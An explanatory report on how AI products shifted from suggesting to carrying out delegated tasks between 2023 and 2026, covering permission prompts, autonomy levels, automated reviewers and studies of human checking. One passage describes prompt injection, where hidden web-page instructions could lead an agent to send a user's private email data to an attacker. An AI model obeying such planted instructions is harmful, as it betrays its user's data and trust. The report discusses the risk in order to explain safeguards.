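# The shift of AI products from suggestion to delegation, 2023 to 2026

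## What is the difference between suggesting and delegating?

In 2023 the best-known AI assistants mostly produced text that a person could use or ignore. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answered questions. GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed, and Microsoft Copilot drafted emails and documents inside office software. By 2026 products with the same names also carried out tasks: they changed code across a whole project, filled in web forms, and ran scheduled work unsupervised. This shift affects how early a person can catch a mistake. Someone can correct a bad draft before sending it, but may not learn of a bad booking until it has already cost money.

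A suggestion, such as an itinerary in a chat window, has no effect until a person accepts, copies or sends it. Delegation means handing over a task, such as rebooking a passenger, so that the AI chooses and carries out the steps itself. The distinction does not depend on how well the AI does the work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, draws a similar line in its discussion of harm. A chatbot often does damage through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do damage directly.

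### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, clicking in a browser or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses almost the same definition but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. *Building effective agents*, an earlier Anthropic guide for developers, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. A workflow for changing a flight would always look up the booking, list the alternatives and email them to the traveller. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so it might read the fare rules, find that a change costs more than a new ticket, and drop the rebooking. To have a test they could apply to real products, Staufer and colleagues required, among other things, that an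 agent can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and can change something on a computer.

A tool call is a single step of this kind. The name is slightly misleading, because the model only requests the call and the application executes it. Aalto University's course text *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* describes the sequence. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. The model responds with a request to use one of them. The application inspects the request, runs the corresponding function and sends the result back to the model. In the example in OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling*, the function returns a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model then writes a sentence about the weather in Paris. Changing a flight takes more calls, perhaps one to find the booking,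 one to list Friday's departures and one to submit the change.

When an agent's model requests an action, the application can check the action before executing it. The application can ask the user to allow the action, which is called a permission prompt. It can run the action without asking, a setting known as auto-approve. Or it can pass the request to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action in the user's place. The agent's model and tools can stay the same in all three cases.

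With computer use, the AI operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so it can work on websites that offer it no purpose-built tool. This makes it harder for an application to tell which of the AI's requests matter. A request labelled "change booking" is easy to recognise as important, but a click at some point on the screen may open a menu or spend 200 dollars, depending on what the page shows.

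A background task is work an agent does while the user is not watching, including scheduled work. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs. A permission prompt in such a task either delays the work until the user returns or has to be removed.

### When a person can check

In plan review, the user reads what the agent intends to do before it starts and can change the plan. In action review, the user checks each step before it runs. In result review, the user checks the finished work. The user can also read the log, a record of what the agent did, after everything has taken effect.

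One of these checks can miss a mistake that another would catch. A plan to "rebook on the cheapest Friday flight" can look fine but result in a 5 a.m. departure. Someone who approves every click has a good chance of stopping a wrong payment, but may not consider whether the trip is still worth taking with one less night there.

Result review is more effective for some kinds of work than others. Programmers often receive an agent's finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that joins the project only when someone merges it, so they can check the work before it takes effect. Anthropic wrote in its guide for developers that automated tests help to show that code works, but that human review remains crucial for judging whether it fits the wider system. With an airline booking, the traveller can review the result only after the agent has paid. Result review alone can therefore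 preserve the human-review norm, the expectation that a person checks AI output before it takes effect, in programming but not in travel booking.

Logs come too late to satisfy the norm anywhere, though they help a user repair damage or trust the agent less next time. They also vary in what they record. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions in 10 of the 30 products they studied. Another 6 gave only summarised reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use. The researchers used public information and ran no experiments on the products, so some of the others may keep better records than their makers have documented.

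### Scales of automation

Engineers ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines long before chatbots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation. Work on these machines also distinguished shared control, in which the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which the person hands over the whole task and may later take it back. Suggestion resembles shared control, and delegation resembles traded control.

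In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by distinguishing four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. A chatbot that compares fares but leaves the booking to the traveller automates much of the analysis and none of the execution. They also argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, since the operator may take on new coordination duties.

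*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces a five-level scale for AI agents back to these works through the levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) named each level after the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They put Operator, an agent OpenAI once sold, at level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

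### Moving a flight from Thursday to Friday

Feng and colleagues compared the levels by sketching how an agent with the same model and tools would handle one research request, about the economic impact of generative AI, at each level. The same comparison works for the request "move my Thursday flight to Friday," which also involves a payment.

| User's role | Who searches | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks |
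|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Traveller, with help on request | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller, throughout |
| 2. Collaborator | Mostly the agent | Traveller, from the agent's shortlist | Either, as the two agree | Traveller edits the plan and follows the work |
| 3. Consultant | Agent | Agent, guided by the traveller's answers | Agent, after consulting the traveller | Traveller comments on the plan and on progress |
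| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | Agent, after the traveller says yes | Traveller, at the payment |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | Agent | Nobody beforehand; the traveller can read the log |

At level 1 the traveller does the job and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the fare rules. The agent mostly makes suggestions at this level, and Feng and colleagues think the "copilot" metaphor fits it. Delegation proper begins at level 2, where the agent drafts a plan, the traveller edits it, and each takes some of the steps. If the agent gets stuck on the airline's website, the traveller can take over the browser and finish the form by hand. At level 3 the traveller may no longer be able to take over. The agent leads and asks questions, such as whether arriving before noon matters more than the change fee, and the traveller directs it by message.

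Moving from level 3 to level 4 removes plan review and limits action review to the payment. The agent no longer asks what the traveller would like. It picks the 10:40 flight and asks only for approval of the fee. It may display its plan, but it does not wait for comments. Feng and colleagues worry that approval at this level turns into rubber-stamping, and the flight example shows how it could. To refuse the 10:40 sensibly, the traveller would have to look at the other flights, which is the work he or she delegated. At level 5 the agent does not ask for approval at all, and the only control left is an emergency off-switch.

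Actual products mix these arrangements. According to Staufer and colleagues, by the end of 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's browser, Comet, acted on its own once the user had sent a request. Command-line programming agents required confirmation before editing files or running commands. HubSpot's business agents required approval by default but could run without it when an event triggered them. ChatGPT's chat window alone covered most of the scale, from plain question-and-answer at level 1 to actions on the web at level 4, and Staufer and colleagues note that a user may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation.

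In February 2026, the default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still required the user to approve each action by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run in a mode where an automated classifier reviews tool calls. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and enterprise customers still had to opt in. For everyone else on those plans, software took over the routine review of actions, but programmers could still read the finished code before merging it.

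A model's capability does not by itself determine where a product falls on the autonomy scale. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, while one that can only use a calculator can run unattended all day. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rival scale by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy increases as capability does.

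The definition separates an agent's autonomy from its ability, but the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level partly mixes the two. The test runs the agent first without help, then adds human involvement until the agent succeeds. An agent that can do the whole job alone would be placed at level 5, even if its designers had built in many permission prompts. The definition is a better guide than the test to what companies did with their products, because a company can add or remove a permission prompt without changing the model. The definition also explains an apparent disagreement. *Defining AI Agents* holds that most agents are not fully autonomous, while Staufer and colleagues place some browser and business agents at level 5. They can both be right if level 5 means only that the user has no way to step in, whatever the agent's ability.

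### Persistence or on-ramp

On-screen review is of little use if the reviewer has stopped looking. Habituation weakens a person's response to a repeated signal, so someone who has clicked "allow" on forty harmless prompts may click it on the forty-first without reading. The programmer Simon Willison called this problem "confirmation fatigue" in an August 2026 weblog post.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less carefully because it usually works. A traveller whose agent has rebooked twenty flights correctly may barely glance at the next confirmation, and experiments have looked for the same lapse in people who supervise reliable machines. Fewer prompts might cure habituation but leave complacency unchanged or make it worse.

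There are two possible accounts of what happened to human checking of AI output between 2023 and 2026. One is that the human-review norm persisted, and people kept checking output before it took effect even as it grew from a line of code to a finished project. The other, the on-ramp hypothesis, is that using assistants made people more willing to accept autonomous agents.

Persistence describes what people do, while the on-ramp hypothesis tries to explain why they do it. A rise in delegation would not be enough to establish the hypothesis, because better models or a new default setting could produce the same rise among people who had never used an assistant. Stronger evidence would compare people who had used assistants with similar people who had not, when both groups first use an agent.

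Both answers can be partly true. Using assistants might get programmers out of the habit of approving individual actions, even if they still read every pull request. Data from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, show a similar mix. Experienced users let actions run without approval in a larger share of sessions than newcomers did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment, and they may not have read the actions that ran before it.

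Both answers could also be wrong. If companies removed the prompts and users left the new setting in place, the norm would have weakened without anyone having learned to trust an agent by using assistants.

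## What did the first assistants ask of their users?

Most assistants released between 2021 and 2023 changed nothing until the user acted. In June 2021, GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many programmers store and share code, announced Copilot as an "AI pair programmer" that would suggest whole lines or entire functions (GitHub, 2021). Each suggestion appeared in grey text at the cursor, and according to GitHub's documentation, programmers pressed Tab to add it to their code.

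GitHub settled on the grey text after several other designs disappointed. Nat Friedman, who ran the company at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the team's first prototype was a chatbot for programming questions. About a quarter of its answers were incredible, and the rest were useless or wrong. The team then tried generating whole functions on request, with several versions to choose from. But reading three blocks of code took effort, and often none of them was good. The team finally succeeded with completions that appeared unasked, usually a single line, which a programmer could accept or ignore at a glance. More than 60% of the GitHub engineers who installed this version were still using it 30 days later.

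OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. It returned only text, and OpenAI (2022) acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT's answers were sometimes "plausible-sounding but incorrect."

Microsoft (2023) announced Microsoft 365 Copilot on 16 March 2023. It worked inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, so users had to do less before its output took effect. They still had to press Send on an email it drafted. But at the launch event, *The Future of Work With AI* (2023), presenters also had Copilot animate a slide in an open presentation. In such cases the user saw the change after it had happened and could undo it. For one sales analysis, Copilot worked in a new sheet, leaving the original data unchanged.

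One demonstration at the same event went beyond suggestion. A presenter used Copilot to build an automated workflow that would summarise a delivery problem, post the summary in a Teams channel and tag the right colleagues. The user reviewed the workflow while building it, but it would then run for every customer "from now on", apparently without anyone reading each post first. The steps were fixed in advance, so this was not an agent, but even in March 2023 Microsoft did not expect a person to approve every output.

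### Copilot, not autopilot

Microsoft asked customers to judge Copilot's output for themselves. Its launch post told them, "You decide what to keep, modify or discard," and warned that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong". At the launch event Sumit Chauhan, a Microsoft executive, asked Copilot for a speech for her daughter's graduation. She pointed out that she could keep the draft, change it or throw it away, and called this a big change in how people interact with software. She also said that nobody would send a draft customer proposal without a thorough review.

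Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, turned the idea into a slogan at the March event, where he said that AI was moving "from autopilot to copilot". He used "autopilot" to mean the older AI behind social media feeds and recommendations, which chooses what people see without consulting them. He repeated the contrast in a May interview on CNBC, which the newsletter Synthedia discussed in *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot*.

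By December, Microsoft had decided against an autopilot design for its own assistant. Nadella told NPR's Steve Inskeep, in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, that the company had designed Copilot so "that the human is in control". He advised people to treat anything it generated, whether code, text or an image, as a first draft, which meant the user still had work to do. Nadella later said at Chatham House that the copilot metaphor had stuck with him when he first saw GitHub Copilot.

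GitHub gave programmers much the same advice. In a post on responsible use, it asked how anyone could know that Copilot's solutions were correct and secure, and answered, "In short, we don't." It told programmers to run and test the code themselves and not to skip code review.

### Who was responsible

The companies also wrote the user's responsibility into their terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), from March of that year, made users responsible for "Content", which covered both what they typed and what ChatGPT returned. OpenAI told them to evaluate the accuracy of output "as appropriate for your use case", including by human review, which left the amount of checking to them. It also limited its liability to the greater of 100 dollars or what the user had paid for the service in the preceding 12 months. In its business terms of August 2023, OpenAI (2023) made customers "solely responsible"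 for how they used the output and for judging its accuracy.

GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, the Copilot product page as it stood at the end of 2022, compared the assistant to a compiler or a pen. Programmers were responsible for the code they wrote with it, and GitHub recommended that they test, review and vet that code before putting it into production. It also advised them to make sure their editor did not compile or run generated code before they had reviewed it. Copilot added code to a file only after the user pressed a key to accept it, but an editor set to compile or run code automatically could then run it before the user had reviewed it.

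Microsoft took on a little more of the risk. In documentation from 2024, it offered to defend commercial customers against copyright suits over Copilot's output if they used its guardrails and content filters. For factual errors, it told users to rely on their own judgement before sending anything to others.

A contract can make users responsible for reading a draft, and a Send button can require them to act, but neither shows that they have read it. Microsoft Design's *Behind the design* named overreliance as one of the biggest risks and proposed "intentional friction", such as asking users who were about to share a document whether they had checked the facts, though a user could answer yes without having checked.

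### How carefully people checked

GitHub reported in 2022 that users accepted 26% of the completions Copilot showed them. This figure is weak evidence that users reviewed the suggestions carefully, because a programmer could reject one without considering it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software recorded a rejection whenever someone simply kept typing something different.

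Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Mozannar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, had 21 programmers complete tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot. The programmers then watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled their activity in 3,137 short segments covering 1,096 suggestions. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, intending to do so later.

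Programmers had sensible reasons to work this way. Code was easier to read once it was in the file, where the editor coloured it by function, and a programmer who received one line at a time might want to judge several together. When the researchers included this later work, their estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with suggestions was nearly double the estimate from the usual measures.

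So programmers were already putting off some review until after they accepted the code, to check a larger block instead of each suggestion. This did not break the human-review norm, since they could still check the block before running or sharing it. But the label records a plan to check, which a busy programmer may not carry out. The sample was also small.

Early studies had mixed results on whether Copilot saved time after accounting for this extra work. Mozannar and colleagues cite a GitHub experiment in which 95 participants had to write a web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. They also cite a study of 24 people that found no significant gain in speed, though participants clearly preferred working with Copilot.

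*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) tested the quality of the checking more directly. Researchers gave some participants an assistant built on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the original Copilot. On most tasks, these participants were more likely than the control group to introduce security vulnerabilities. They were also more likely to rate their insecure answers as secure. Participants who put more work into their requests, for instance by supplying helper functions, were more likely to write secure code. The misplaced confidence is the more worrying result for the norm of checking, because someone who believes the code is safe has little reason to look at it again.

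*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) was more reassuring. The researchers asked 58 student programmers to build a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can open security holes. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's, and the researchers concluded that the assistants did not introduce new security risks. Both results could be right, because Sandoval and colleagues set a single exercise in one language, whereas the other team used a range of security-related tasks in several languages.

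Later work suggests that professionals, too, have trouble noticing insecure code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional developers as they did programming tasks both with and without Copilot. The tasks involved security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. Copilot helped the developers write working code, especially on the more complex tasks, but gave them only limited help in using the functions securely. Although the researchers had told participants that they would evaluate security, only a few explicitly considered it when working with Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. The study shows that people can miss insecure code even when they have every opportunity to check and have been told what to check for, though it does not establish that Copilot made the code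 less secure than it would otherwise have been.

### Principle or precaution

The norm of human review should have weakened as models improved if companies asked for it because the models made too many mistakes, but not if they asked for it because they thought people ought to stay in charge.

There is good evidence that unreliability shaped the early products. Friedman's team abandoned its chatbot because most of its answers were bad. GitHub warned that Copilot did not test the code it suggested, and OpenAI cited the "probabilistic nature of machine learning" as the reason for its advice on human review. Inskeep reported that engineers had developed the copilot concept with the limitations of both the technology and its users in mind.

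Microsoft also presented human control as valuable in itself. Nadella called it "a conscious design choice" to put human agency at the centre of the product. The company's designers said Copilot needed oversight both because it could be wrong and because the best results came from going back and forth with it. They expected to put less emphasis on teaching people to write prompts as users grew more familiar with the technology, but did not say the same about fact-checking.

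Some of this language served Microsoft's interests. Jared Spataro (2023), another Microsoft executive, wrote in Fortune that control was "key to both dispelling fears and embracing A.I. at work". Synthedia read Nadella's contrast as an implicit argument against regulation, since a technology that leaves people in control seems to need less of it. These motives make the slogans weak evidence of a lasting commitment, even if they may have been sincere.

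The most durable reason to review an assistant's output came from programming practice. GitHub told users to vet Copilot's suggestions "like any other code". Programmers already reviewed one another's work before AI assistants arrived, so a more accurate model would not remove this reason for checking. Office workers had no equally general custom of having a colleague approve each email. Precaution was probably the main reason for the early designs, though in software the older practice of code review also supported checking.

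Many workers already wanted more than a first draft. In the Microsoft survey that Spataro cited, 70% of employees said they would hand as much of their work as possible to AI. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this result, and people who want to offload work may still intend to check it. But the survey appeared in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, when Microsoft 365 Copilot was still in limited testing. This counts somewhat against the on-ramp hypothesis, because much of the willingness to delegate seems to have existed before most office workers could have acquired it from using assistants.

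That same month, Synthedia predicted that autopilot would be "far more attractive" than copilot as the technology matured. Copilot kept its grey-text suggestions after GitHub added agents. In 2026, Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* still described a programmer who reviews each suggestion and accepts it, accepts part of it or keeps typing. It recommended the feature to people who "want to keep writing code" themselves.

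## How did ChatGPT go from plugins to tasks that run for hours?

For its first four months, ChatGPT could only return text. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let the chatbot call other companies' services. By July 2026, OpenAI offered an agent that could work on a project for hours, using the customer's apps and files. OpenAI attached safeguards to most of the steps in between, and later turned some of those safeguards into settings.

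### Plugins, code and custom GPTs

The first plugins came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. ChatGPT used them through tool calls, and most did not complete transactions. ChatGPT could put together an Instacart order, but the user went to Instacart's site to pay. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could read web pages but not submit forms. Zapier's plugin, which linked ChatGPT to thousands of other apps, could do more, such as send messages.

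On the same day, OpenAI announced a tool for running code, which it opened to Plus subscribers in July 2023. ChatGPT wrote Python code, ran it on files the user had uploaded, read any error messages and tried again. It did not need to ask permission before each run because the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers without internet access. A mistake could spoil a chart, which the user could check before sharing, but it could not delete a customer's records.

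In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could adapt to a purpose without programming. Builders could add "actions", calls to an outside service such as a calendar or a customer database, and could label each operation as consequential or not. ChatGPT asked for the user's permission every time before it ran a consequential operation. For the others, it also offered an "always allow" button, a form of auto-approve. If the builder left out the label, ChatGPT treated requests that only fetched data as not consequential and all others as consequential.

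Actions called outside services in much the same way as plugins, which made plugins redundant. OpenAI blocked new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April. It later revived the name, and in 2026 "plugins" again meant connections between ChatGPT and services such as Slack or Google Drive.

### Unattended work without side effects

At the start of 2025 OpenAI released two features that worked without supervision and one that acted on websites, all within three weeks.

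OpenAI released a test version of scheduled tasks to paying users on 14 January. They could ask for a news summary every morning, and ChatGPT would produce it on OpenAI's servers and send a notification. Deep research followed on 2 February. It asked a few clarifying questions, spent 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages, and returned a report with citations.

Neither feature paused for the user's approval while it worked, and at launch neither had much need to, because both produced text that the user could read before relying on it. The user had delegated the reading and the choice of sources, and a poor choice might be hard to spot in a long report, but the feature had not yet changed anything outside the conversation.

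### How Operator kept the user involved

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025), who paid 200 dollars a month (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). The agent worked through computer use in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and it could place orders. Users could run several tasks at once. OpenAI's example was ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp.

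OpenAI wrote that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email, but did not guarantee that it would. Clicks on a web page, unlike the actions of a custom GPT, carried no labels, so OpenAI relied on training to make Operator recognise the ones that would spend money.

Operator handed the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). OpenAI said that Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user entered in this "takeover mode". Somebody therefore had to be there at the start of any task that involved an account. Takeover mode protected the password more than the account, because Operator could act inside the account once the user had logged in and returned control.

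Watch mode covered part of this gap by requiring the user to supervise Operator closely on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, and catch mistakes directly. Unlike confirmation, it did not depend on the agent recognising which click was important. But it took more of the user's time than any other safeguard, so delegating the job saved little. It was also hard to enforce, because software can check whether a window is open much more easily than whether anyone is reading it.

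OpenAI trained Operator to decline some tasks outright, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications. A second AI model monitored for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. At this stage, the second model supplemented the user's own checks.

### ChatGPT agent joins the two

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with deep research to make ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it had its own virtual computer, with a browser, a text-only browser for quick reading, and a terminal for running commands. It could read a user's calendar, research the companies in it and build a slide deck about them. OpenAI offered it to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, with a monthly limit of 400 messages for Pro and 40 for most other subscribers.

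The safeguards carried over from Operator with small changes. ChatGPT asked permission before steps with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, and refused to make bank transfers. Watch mode applied to certain critical tasks, including sending emails. Connections to services like Gmail let ChatGPT read messages, but it still had to ask the user to log in through the browser before it could act on those sites.

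Confirmation was now also meant to protect users from prompt injection, an attack in which a web page contains hidden instructions that an agent may mistake for its user's. An agent with access to someone's email could, for example, send private data to the attacker. OpenAI wrote that asking for confirmation before consequential actions reduced the risk, since the user might notice a step they hadn't requested. Even as better models made fewer mistakes of their own, users would still need some defence against these attacks.

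The same release made supervision harder. Users could set a completed task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday morning, and the phone app notified them when the agent had finished. Users who relied on the notification were probably doing something else while the agent worked, which matters more when the task is sending an email than when it is writing a report. The launch post did not explain what a repeating task would do when it reached a step that required someone to watch.

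OpenAI also wrote that it would continue to "adjust the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. That could mean more oversight or less, but making the agent more useful is a reason to require less. This is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI saw these checks as a precaution suited to the product at the time and expected to relax some of them.

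### Atlas and its closure

Atlas, which OpenAI launched on 21 October 2025, moved the agent into the user's own browser. Operator's browser had started out not logged in to any accounts, and the user took over to log in. In Atlas the user might already be logged in to a bank, a shop and an employer's systems, so the login step no longer kept the agent out of those accounts.

To compensate for this, OpenAI limited what the agent could do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), it could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other apps on the computer. It paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, add that the agent could not use saved passwords and that ChatGPT was trained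 to ask before "many important actions".

OpenAI released two updates to ChatGPT's agent in February 2026. One improved the automatic switching between chat and agent mode, so that fewer users would send chat messages to the agent by accident. The other made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs that few users would watch from start to finish, such as searching hundreds of emails for things to do.

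In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire its Atlas browser. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported a closing date of 9 August, less than ten months after the launch. OpenAI moved Atlas's functions to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, another browser in its cloud, and a Chrome extension.

OpenAI does not seem to have published user numbers for Atlas, so the closure is hard to interpret. Trying Atlas meant changing browsers. At launch it ran only on Macs, and only paying subscribers could use the agent. Many people might want an agent to fill in forms but still prefer to stay with Chrome. OpenAI's James Sun came close to admitting this when he said that Atlas users "took a leap of faith on a new browser". OpenAI also kept building browser agents, which suggests it had found some demand for them. But companies do keep unpopular features for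 strategic reasons, and Stan describes the closure as part of an effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic.

When OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, it wrote that many of the requests people had given Operator were better suited to deep research. People often used Operator to find information rather than to act on websites, which is one sign that demand for browser delegation was narrower than OpenAI had hoped. The closure of Atlas is better evidence against a separate browser than against browser delegation, but demand for delegation may have been modest too.

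The move also removed some limits. Atlas's agent could not access other apps or download files. In the desktop app, ChatGPT can click, type and move files across the user's programs in the background. Stan reports that the app's built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files.

### Workspace agents and ChatGPT Work

Before closing Atlas, OpenAI had begun to offer agents that teams could delegate work to. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), from 22 April, describes these agents as "an evolution of GPTs". A custom GPT ran only when someone typed a request, while a workspace agent ran in OpenAI's cloud and could start on a schedule or pick up requests from a Slack channel. At Rippling, a software company, a sales consultant built one that researches customers and posts a briefing on every deal. Rippling said this work had previously taken sales staff five or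 six hours a week.

OpenAI let teams decide whether a workspace agent had to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email. This meant that one person decided when the agent had to ask, and colleagues who later used it might not know what it did without asking.

At about the same time, OpenAI began to market Codex, its programming agent, to people who do not program. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Codex?* (2026) describes ChatGPT as helping people think about their work, while Codex "helps you hand off parts of the work itself", which is almost exactly the distinction between suggestion and delegation.

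ChatGPT Work added that second function to ChatGPT on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a project into smaller steps and completes them on its own, working for hours if necessary. On the web and on phones, it runs in the cloud. In the desktop app, it can also use local files and programs. It can work once, on a schedule, or in response to an event. In one of OpenAI's examples, it updates documents based on new Slack and Teams messages and shares important changes with the team while the user is away.

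By December, users could also set a task to start whenever a Gmail message arrived, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Approval requirements still applied to these tasks.

### Which safeguards survived

Users still had to approve some actions, but they gained much more control over when ChatGPT asked them. OpenAI had decided when Operator needed approval, but it told ChatGPT Work customers that they decide "when it should check in" and when it needs their approval to act.

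OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels for connected apps. At the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. At the second, it reads freely but asks before making changes. At the third, it takes low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. At the loosest, it carries out every supported action without asking. OpenAI labels this last level an elevated risk and omits it from the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for individual apps. OpenAI's examples of actions that can call for additional review include sending an email and making a purchase, as they did for Operator, but a user may now be able to waive confirmation in advance.

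When ChatGPT asks to act in an app, it does not show the "always allow" button to employees whose company manages their account, or to anyone whose request needs an additional safety review. Users who talk to ChatGPT Work on the web or a phone must approve actions with the on-screen controls, not by voice. OpenAI also has an AI model review important actions before they run, as it does in Codex.

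ChatGPT's work on the user's own computer follows the older sandbox approach. OpenAI's *权限*, a guide to permissions in the desktop app, describes a default mode in which ChatGPT can edit files and run routine commands within one workspace without asking. It stops before using the internet or going outside the workspace. To give it full access, users must first turn on that option in the settings.

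The December help page for ChatGPT Work covers approvals but doesn't mention the other two safeguards, handing back the browser for logins and a mode that requires the user to watch. OpenAI may have kept both, but it can't require users to watch every task, because it advertises the product for work done while they are away. Some supervision now depends on advice to users. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a Californian university's guidance for its own users, tells them to review actions and results carefully, especially when a task involves logged-in websites or messages to outsiders. Operator's software had enforced supervision on some of the same kinds of site.

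### Dots and the merged window

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that stay on all the time. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can suggest next steps or complete them. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Users can also write rules for what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and enabled them by default for Enterprise customers.

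At every earlier step the user chose the task, but a dot can propose one. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This follows the norm of human review, but the user may first hear of the refund when asked to approve it, and then has to judge at the same time whether the idea is sensible and whether the details are right.

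OpenAI also began to merge chatting and delegating. *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) reported on 2 November that the company planned to combine the two tabs, starting with selected users. The merged version has a single usage limit, according to *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026). Picking the Work tab had reminded users that they were about to delegate a task. Without that step, they depend more on permission prompts to know when a request will have effects outside the conversation. The accidental agent sessions in Atlas suggest that some users will be surprised by those effects.

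### How many people delegate

All the usage figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting large numbers. Codex began as a programming agent, but when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it reported that more than 1 million of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users used it for work outside software development. Later in July the two products together had 10 million users, nearly double the number at the start of the month, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Bloomberg. By the end of September they had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

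ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users at that point, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and the agents had about 3% as many. The growth was very fast, but it came after OpenAI put an agent inside an app people already had, which may explain it as much as any change in their attitudes. The figures don't show what people delegated, which permission level they chose, or whether they read the results.

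The last column of the table shows when a user could read the finished work, since none of these products required anyone to read it.

| Step | Where it ran | Plan review | Action review | Chance for result review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins, March 2023 | Other companies' services | None | Varied by plugin | Usually before any purchase |
| Code execution, July 2023 | OpenAI's sandbox | None | None | Before use |
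| GPTs with actions, November 2023 | Outside services | None | Every consequential call; others until "always allow" | After the call |
| Scheduled tasks, January 2025 | OpenAI's servers | User wrote the instructions | None | Before use |
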